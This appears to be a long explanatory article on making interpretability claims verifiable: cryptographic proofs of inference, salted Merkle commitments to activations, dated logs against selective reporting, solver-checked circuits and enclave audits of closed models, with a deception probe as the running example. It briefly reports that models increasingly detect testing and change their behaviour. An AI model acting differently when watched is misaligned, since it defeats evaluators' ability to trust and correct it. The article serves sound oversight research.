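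Sable isn't zero-knowledge, because each proof reveals some information about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model, so Sable suits open models for now. But anyone with open weights and a GPU can rerun the integer model and compare the bytes, using a fortieth of the compute that proving it takes. For interpretability, a Sable proof would therefore mostly help readers who lack the hardware.

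Sable also applies a random rotation to the model's internal vectors, which makes them easier to store in 8 bits. If the rotation applies to the residual stream, as in the published method that Solberg follows, an SAE trained on the original model would give meaningless results until researchers rotate the vectors back. The rotation preserves lengths and angles, so a probe direction rotated in the same way gives the same score, apart from rounding.

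### FlashProve-Next proves samples of the real run

Song objects to integer substitutes because they aren't what the provider runs and because their failures can leak secrets. If the floating-point reply differs too much from the integer model's, an honest provider can't produce a proof. Whether this happens depends on the hidden activations, so a customer who sends enough requests and notes which replies lack a proof learns something the system should hide.

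FlashProve-Next therefore commits to the trace of the ordinary production run, and a background program proves a random sample of its blocks. For each sampled block, the proof recalculates the result from the inputs the engine used and accepts the engine's output if it lies within a stated error. For example, a GPU may return 256 or 258 for the sum of 256, 1, 1 and 1. The exact value is 259, so an allowed error of 3 accepts both answers. The check on each block starts from the engine's own output for the previous block, so rounding errors don't build up from layer to layer and the tolerance can stay small. In calibration runs on five models, none of 1.85 million matrix and expert blocks failed, nor did any of 1.96 million rows from other operations.

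Song's weight commitment also has no limit on the number of proofs, because the prover opens it only inside the proof. But proving is slow. A proof for Qwen3-0.6B took 450.2 seconds on an RTX 6000D GPU, with the smaller of Song's two standard sample sizes. FlashProve needs about 59 seconds for a model that uses nearly 30 times as many parameters per token, though on a different GPU. Song's proofs are smaller, at 8 MiB, and the system rejected the cheating attempts in all 14 tests. Song, an independent researcher, published the code and raw measurements, so others can check them.

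### Adding an activation or a probe to the proof

These systems prove statements about text, but their proofs already cover the intermediate values. A laboratory could extend the statement with a claim such as "the vector at layer 20, token 640, gives this probe a score of 3.2". The verifier would learn the score without seeing the vector, which may be necessary when the transcript is confidential.

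In an integer system this looks like a small addition. Sable represents each tensor by a formula that passes through all its numbers. For the four numbers of the toy tree, the formula is

f(*r*, *s*) = 12(1 − *r*)(1 − *s*) + 7*r*(1 − *s*) + 30(1 − *r*)*s* + 5*rs*

If *r* and *s* are each 0 or 1, f(*r*, *s*) is one of the original numbers, such as f(0, 1) = 30. At other points it mixes all four, as in f(2, 3) = −64, and the proof checks f at random points of this kind. The proof system already supports claims about the value of f at a chosen point, so releasing one activation would mean making such a claim at a point whose coordinates are all 0 or 1.

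A linear probe multiplies the vector by a list of weights and adds the results. For a vector of 4,096 numbers, this takes 4,096 multiplications, compared with about 17 billion per token in Llama 4 Maverick. An SAE takes more multiplications. The encoder for Gemma-2-9B has about 5% as many weights as the model, and for a "top *k*" SAE the proof must also show that no more than *k* − 1 other features were stronger. The laboratory could reduce the proving work by leaving out the model's layers after the SAE, which don't affect the SAE's features.

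These are only estimates of what an extension would involve. Liang and colleagues' method already proves a hidden model's score on test sequences, which is a statement about the model's behaviour rather than a single reply. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that groups at the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab discussed proofs of other properties, such as the amount of computation used in training. According to Infobae, Anthropic's intended uses include proving that a safety analysis used a particular model.

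An advantage of Song's design is that its trace contains the floating-point activations that researchers study. The design treats them as secret, so the laboratory would need a rule for opening a chosen leaf or for running a probe on it inside the proof. Sampling would also have to change. Lowering the tolerated share of bad computation from a half to a tenth already raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073, and the proving work by the same factor, 6.6. By the same formula, catching one forged vector among 32,000 would take about 2.3 million samples from each of three pools, far more than there are vectors. Proving every block that leads to the chosen vector, from the prompt up to layer 20, would take less work.

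Even then, each of those blocks may be wrong by the permitted error, so a forger could push every block slightly towards the same feature. The laboratory would have to measure how far a feature could move this way over 20 layers before relying on such a proof.

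## From verified activations to a trustworthy interpretability claim

Reruns, protected hardware and proofs can help show which numbers a model computed. Getting from those numbers to an interpretability claim about the model takes several more steps. Suppose a laboratory announces that a linear probe on layer 20 separates deceptive from honest replies with 95% accuracy. The laboratory collected 2,000 replies, half of them deceptive, and recorded the layer-20 vector at the last token of each. It trained the probe on 1,600 of these vectors and tested it on the other 400, of which the probe classified 380 correctly.

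### The links in one claim

The laboratory commits to the vectors in a salted tree with one leaf per reply. With 2,048 leaves after padding, each opening takes 8,576 bytes, so opening the 400 test vectors takes about 3.4 MB. The verifier applies the probe to each vector and compares the sign of the score with the reply's label. A laptop can do this in less than a second. If 380 of the 400 signs match, the 95% accuracy follows from the committed vectors, the probe and the labels.

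The rest of the claim depends on other things that the laboratory can also commit to:

| Item | What a commitment shows | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The laboratory did not swap snapshots later | These weights belong to the model in the announcement |
| Prompts and replies | Nobody edited them later | The model wrote the replies, and they are good examples of deception |
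| Run conditions | Which settings a rerun has to reproduce | The original run used these settings |
| Capture code | Which tensor "layer 20" refers to | This code ran, and it has no bugs |
| Activations | The opened vectors are the ones the laboratory fixed earlier | The model computed them from these prompts |
| Labels and test split | Nobody relabelled or moved a reply later | The labels are right |
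| Probe | The laboratory used one probe throughout | The probe responds to deception |
| Training code and seeds | Which procedure should reproduce the probe | How many other procedures the laboratory tried |
| Analysis code | How the laboratory calculated the 95% | The calculation suits the claim |

The labels are small and easy to overlook, but committing to them before training the probe makes any later change visible. Otherwise, the laboratory could review its 20 misses, decide that the annotators were wrong each time, and raise the accuracy to 100% without readers knowing that the labels had changed. Some of those corrections might be justified. Label leaves need salts more than most, because a label has only two possible values.

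The verifier can check the probe by retraining it on the opened training vectors. This is quick and usually doesn't require a byte-for-byte match, because common training methods for linear probes have a single best solution. A published hash of the capture code identifies the program the laboratory says it ran, but the verifier needs a rerun or a signed statement from protected hardware to know that the laboratory ran it.

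### Correct numbers with a wrong conclusion

An unreviewed forum report on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, contains an example of a misleading result. The researchers tried to extract facts from the model's hidden states, such as a person's native language. They hid the native-language entries in a large database of facts and accepted an answer only if the remaining entries supported it through at least two independent routes. All 55 answers they accepted were correct.

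The researchers later tried guessing "French" for everybody. The same procedure accepted 63 of these guesses, and 88.9% of them were correct. A method that ignores the model therefore does almost as well as the original, because French is a common answer in the data and the database contains many routes to it. If each accepted answer had an independent 88.9% chance of being right, a perfect score of 55 out of 55 would happen about once in 650 attempts. The original method was probably better than constant guessing, but by much less than its perfect score suggested.

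A smaller effect remained after the researchers excluded the common answers. They searched 62,000 subjects and extracted 696 facts, compared with 32 when they deliberately used the wrong subject's hidden state. Outside sources covered 107 of the 400 facts they sampled, and 90.7% of those 107 were correct. The root of a Merkle tree over the hidden states would have been the same whether or not anyone had tried guessing "French".

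Base rates also affect how often the deception probe's flags are correct. Half of the replies in its test set were deceptive, but in ordinary use the share might be 1%. If the probe is right 95% of the time on both deceptive and honest replies, then out of 10,000 replies it would flag 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones, so only about 16% of the flagged replies would be deceptive.

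The probe may also have learned something that merely accompanies deception. If the laboratory produced the deceptive replies by telling the model to lie, the probe could be detecting that instruction. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) recommends following up a probe with causal interventions. The laboratory could remove the probe's direction from the layer-20 vectors and see whether the model lies less often. It could also test the probe on replies in which the model told the truth despite an instruction to lie.

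Sometimes the mistake is in the metric. Lan and colleagues describe a hypothetical study of a medical model that marks possible heart attacks as urgent. The researchers patch activations into the model and rate each component by how much it raises the probability of the word "urgent". Auditors record the model checkpoint, tokenizer, seeds, hardware, code version and evaluation set, then reproduce the main plots with similar effect sizes. When they instead measure the difference between the logits for "urgent" and "not urgent", several of the components rated as important have no effect or a negative one.

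For example, suppose the model gives "urgent" 20%, "not urgent" 30% and all other words 50%, and patching changes these to 30%, 50% and 20%. The probability of "urgent" has risen by half, but the odds favoring "not urgent" over "urgent" have also risen, from 3:2 to 5:3. The auditors in the example reject the study's main claim, although they could reproduce its numbers.

### Opening only the favourable run

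Salted roots make selective reporting easy to hide. A laboratory can run an experiment 100 times, publish a root for each run and open only the best one. The other 99 roots look like random strings, so nobody can tell that they come from failed runs.

Suppose the probe has learned nothing and each test uses only 20 replies, half of them deceptive. Luck alone gives 15 or more correct answers about 2% of the time. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one reaches this 75% mark is about 88%. A researcher can make 100 attempts without intending to mislead, for example by trying ten layers, five token positions and two random seeds. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the real chance would be lower. A larger test set reduces it much more. With 400 replies, the best of 100 useless probes would reach even 60% less than 1% of the time.

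*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from ordinary benchmarking in which a leading laboratory tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published only the top scorer. The published score in such a case can be genuine, but readers don't see the other 26 scores.

SAEs make the problem worse because they have so many features. In another experiment in the forum report on Qwen, the researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 features and looked for ones that matched known categories. A test that wrongly passes 5% of candidates would pass about 1,200 of these by chance. The researchers' first test was stricter and found 41 matching features, but 23 random directions also passed it. They then required each feature to beat the best of 24,576 random directions, and none did. They think the SAE may have had too little data, at about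 eight usable activations per feature.

### Dated logs and the order of commitments

Publishing commitment roots in a dated public log makes selective reporting harder. Such a log is usually a Merkle tree to which the operator only adds leaves, one per entry. The operator regularly publishes the log's new root, and anyone can request a short proof that the new log begins with the old one. Web browsers use such logs to detect wrongly issued website certificates. Independent observers have to keep copies of the log's roots, because otherwise the operator could show different versions to different people.

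An entry from 3 March shows that the laboratory had the root by that date, but the activations could be much older. To show that a run took place after a certain moment, the laboratory can select its transcripts using an unpredictable public value, such as the hash of a new blockchain block.

Committing to activations before choosing the analysis stops the laboratory from editing the vectors to suit the analysis. It can still choose an analysis that suits the vectors, since it can look at its own data at any time. The plan therefore has to enter the log before the test data exist. For the deception probe, the order could be:

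1. The laboratory logs a root for its plan, which specifies the layer, the token position, the metric, the result that would count as success and the rules for excluding replies.
2. It trains the probe and logs a root for the probe's weights.
3. An outsider supplies or selects the test transcripts, and annotators label them without seeing the probe's scores. The laboratory logs the labels.
4. The laboratory captures the activations and logs their root.
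5. The laboratory opens the vectors and reports the result, whatever it is.

At the end, the laboratory accounts for every root in the log. It can do this without opening all the activations if each tree has one leaf that states the run's purpose and main result. Opening that leaf for 100 runs takes roughly 50 kB of data. Readers would then see that a result of 75% was the best of 100 runs. Some runs never produce a tree because they crash or somebody stops them when the early results look bad. To include those, the laboratory has to log each run before it starts.

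The laboratory can leave runs out of the log. Having the outsider choose the transcripts in step 3 protects better against this, because even if the laboratory has secretly trained 1,000 probes, it must commit to one before it knows which transcripts will be used to test it.

A rigid plan would suit some interpretability research badly, because researchers often discover what they are looking for by browsing features and transcripts. They can still explore one set of transcripts, then register what they found and test it on another. If a plan contains a mistake, they can add a dated correction to the log, and readers can judge whether the change was reasonable.

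### Guidelines, checklists and grades

Lan and colleagues begin with two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a small neural network. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their different methods had made them impossible to compare. Activation commitments would not have settled this disagreement, because nobody disputed the numbers.

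Their position paper proposes a public platform where researchers post replications, criticisms and negative results that would not fill a paper of their own. Practices that prove useful there would become guidelines for auditors. The paper also proposes a map that links each claim to the exact plots, experiments and assumptions it depends on, so that a claim loses support when one of its assumptions fails. A Merkle root and a leaf address would fit well into this map because they identify a single vector more precisely than a citation to a paper can.

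The paper also includes a simple auditing tool that uses a language model to check whether a written explanation of a circuit offers evidence on ten points. A *circuit* is a small set of a model's components and connections thought to carry out a task. The points include whether the circuit is sufficient for the task, whether each part is necessary, and whether the result holds on new data. In a demonstration, the tool gave eight passes and two fails to a toy explanation of how a model picks the right name in a sentence. The explanation lacked tests from several random starting points and an examination of what happens when two components are equally good candidates for removal.

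This checklist covers only the text, so an ablation that never took place could pass as easily as a real one. If the laboratory also committed to both the ablated and the normal run, an auditor could check that the experiment happened and gave the stated result.

For more detailed judgements, Lan and colleagues suggest a logic in which a statement can be partly true, with a value from 0 to 1. A circuit might get 0.92 for "this circuit is minimal", based on how much the model's performance drops when an auditor removes each connection. That meets a threshold of 0.90 but not 0.95, and a set of thresholds would convert the score into a grade from A to E. This grading scheme is only a sketch. The grades could look more objective than they are, because somebody has to choose the rules and the performance measure. Lan and colleagues leave the final decision to people and warn that passing an audit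 doesn't make a study sound.

Lan and colleagues argue that a few minimal rules, open to revision, would leave plenty of room for new methods. Some researchers would say that the field is too young and changes too quickly for standards, but Lan and colleagues think activation patching and steering are likely to remain in use. Their argument seems strongest for basic requirements, such as comparing every result with a random baseline. The "French" guess is one such baseline and takes almost no effort to run.

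### A circuit that a solver can check

Somani (2026) takes a much stricter approach in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*. The aim is to state a claim about a circuit so precisely that software can either prove it for every input in a declared set or find a counterexample. One task is to close a quotation with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. A few lines of code define the right answer, so the claim that the circuit "does the task" has an exact meaning.

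Somani first searched for existing circuits in a model the size of GPT-2, which has 144 attention heads. The 128 prompts in the pilot data turned out to be 16 prompts, each repeated eight times. A hash of this file would still have verified, but if a researcher had split the 128 rows at random into training and test data, almost every test prompt would have had an identical copy in the training set.

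Somani then ran three rounds with new prompts. In each round, Somani chose a circuit using the earlier prompts and tested it once on prompts that had played no part in the choice. After the test, those prompts counted as used and could serve only for development. A second task, with square and curly brackets, followed the same procedure:

| Round | Prompts for choosing | New test prompts | Quote circuit correct | Bracket circuit correct |
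|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| B | 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| C | 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

The perfect bracket result in round C required all 144 heads, so the search had hardly simplified the model. The 17-connection quote circuit made one mistake. Somani reports every round, including the defective pilot, so readers can see how many attempts preceded the final result.

Since none of the small circuits was reliably exact, Somani built one. This involved removing the model's normalisation steps, replacing an attention head with a short program and retraining only the parts attached to that program. The resulting circuit has three connections and gives the right answer on all 1,280 prompts from round C, split equally between single and double quotes. Somani proved four properties for these prompts:

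- The circuit agrees with the few lines of code that define the task.
- Irrelevant changes to the text don't affect the answer.
- Removing any of the three connections produces errors, on 640 prompts in each case.
- Small changes to the final activation vector can't change the answer.

The fourth property covers infinitely many vectors, so nobody could check it by trying them all. But the logits are linear functions of the final vector, so a simple formula gives the largest safe change. If the right token leads another token by 2 logits and the absolute differences between their output weights add up to 100, every number in the vector can move by up to 0.02 before the other token could overtake it. The smallest limit across the 1,280 prompts was 0.0151, above the target of 0.01. The complete verification took 66.61 seconds.

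The proof applies to the rebuilt model. Before the rebuild, Somani switched off the two attention heads that seemed to perform the task, and the model still answered 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts correctly, so it has another way of doing the task that the explanation leaves out. Somani also found a counterexample outside the declared set. The calculations use exact fractions, so they don't prove anything about the exact bytes a GPU produces, though the logits agree to about one part in a hundred million.

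Somani had also planned to require that every replaced head be necessary on its own. After one head turned out to be redundant, Somani changed the requirement and explained the change in the paper. A dated log would let readers confirm when such a change happened.

This method probably can't be applied to the deception probe, because nobody has a program that defines deception in the way a program can define the right closing quotation mark. A solver could prove that small changes to the layer-20 vector don't change the probe's answer, which would be useful against rounding errors and forgers, but it couldn't prove that the probe detects lies.

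Somani publishes hashes of the prompts, the final model and every parameter that had to stay unchanged. The hashes are plain, which suits public data, and they don't cover activations. No interpretability study seems to have published a salted root over its activations, so the procedures described here haven't been tested in a real dispute.

### Auditing a closed model in protected hardware

Deception is one of the main reasons outsiders want access to activations. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) points out that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, which makes tests based only on replies less reliable. But laboratories rarely give outsiders the weights, and auditors may not want to show laboratories their test prompts.

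A trusted execution environment, often called an *enclave*, can keep both secret. AFTUNE used one on a CPU, where it could rerun only small parts of the model. Recent NVIDIA GPUs can run a whole model in an enclave, and Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%.

The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed Google model, and private prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark. The evaluators received overall scores, and neither side saw the other's data. Google employees wrote much of the paper, which describes the pilot as the first of its kind for a model and a benchmark that are both private.

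The evaluators' confidence depends on *attestation*, a signed report of what is running in the enclave. Each chip derives its signing key from secret numbers that the manufacturer built into it. When the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, and the final report contains all the hashes. The auditor supplies a nonce so that nobody can reuse an old report. The auditor sends the prompts only after building the same software from public source code and checking that its hashes match those in the report.

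Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has designed a similar audit for activations. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe the design and a first test in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. Both work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave platform and has a commercial interest in it. The auditor can capture activations, steer the model and calculate gradients, while output controls limit what leaves the enclave. The test used vllm-lens, an open-source interpretability tool from the UK AI Security Institute, on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters.

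Capturing activations makes the enclave noticeably slower. With CUDA graphs switched off for the hooks, the CPU has to send the GPU hundreds of separate instructions for each token, and the enclave encrypts this traffic. For GLM-5.1, the enclave added 6.7% to the running time with graphs on, and 33.4% with vllm-lens. The post also has timings in seconds for another model:

| Software | Without enclave | With enclave |
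|---|---|---|
| Standard vLLM | 0.445 | 0.494 |
| CUDA graphs off | 1.589 | 2.114 |
| CUDA graphs off, with vllm-lens | 1.567 | 2.168 |

Most of the slowdown comes from switching off the graphs, which makes the run 3.6 times as long even without an enclave. With everything combined, the run takes 4.9 times as long as with standard vLLM. That would be easily manageable for an audit of a few hundred transcripts. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect a future version could switch off graphs only for the layers with hooks.

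Attestation would provide evidence of where the activations came from, which the root alone does not. For the deception probe, the enclave could hash the weights and transcripts, run the model, capture the layer-20 vectors and build the salted tree. If it then signed the root together with those hashes and the report on its software, the auditor would have good evidence that this software computed the vectors from those weights and transcripts. The laboratory could still build a tree from invented vectors, but it would have to break the hardware or the software inside it to get the enclave's signature on that tree's root.

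The root is also useful to an auditor who already has attestation. The enclave loses its memory when it shuts down, and the auditor leaves with only the results both sides agreed to release. If the enclave exports an encrypted copy of the vectors and salts for the laboratory to keep, the auditor can return a year later with a better probe, and the laboratory can open the vectors against the signed root. The root is only 32 bytes, so it fits within almost any limit on outgoing data.

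Several gaps in the original claim remain. The labels could still be wrong. An enclave doesn't detect faulty capture code, so a hook mistakenly placed on layer 21 would still produce a valid signature. The hash of the weights identifies the deployed model only if the laboratory has published a matching hash for that model.

The laboratory could also run the enclave 20 times and show the auditor only one report. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes an attested system with a tamper-evident log outside the enclave. An interpretability audit could use such a log to record every launch, and the agreed software could withhold each result until the log confirms the entry.

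Finally, the auditor has to trust the hardware. Trask and colleagues assume that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer won't work together against the user. In the Gemini pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the evaluators' protection against Google depended mainly on the chip manufacturers. A laboratory could address this by using another company's cloud, if it is willing to send its encrypted weights there.

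The Gemini pilot involved a closed model but released only benchmark scores. Pour Demain's test captured activations, but from a model whose developer publishes weights. An audit that captures activations from a closed model would have to combine the two. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* considers the enclave hardware ready for use, but says the tools for inspecting a model inside it still need to be built and tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise notes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those organisations have put in place.
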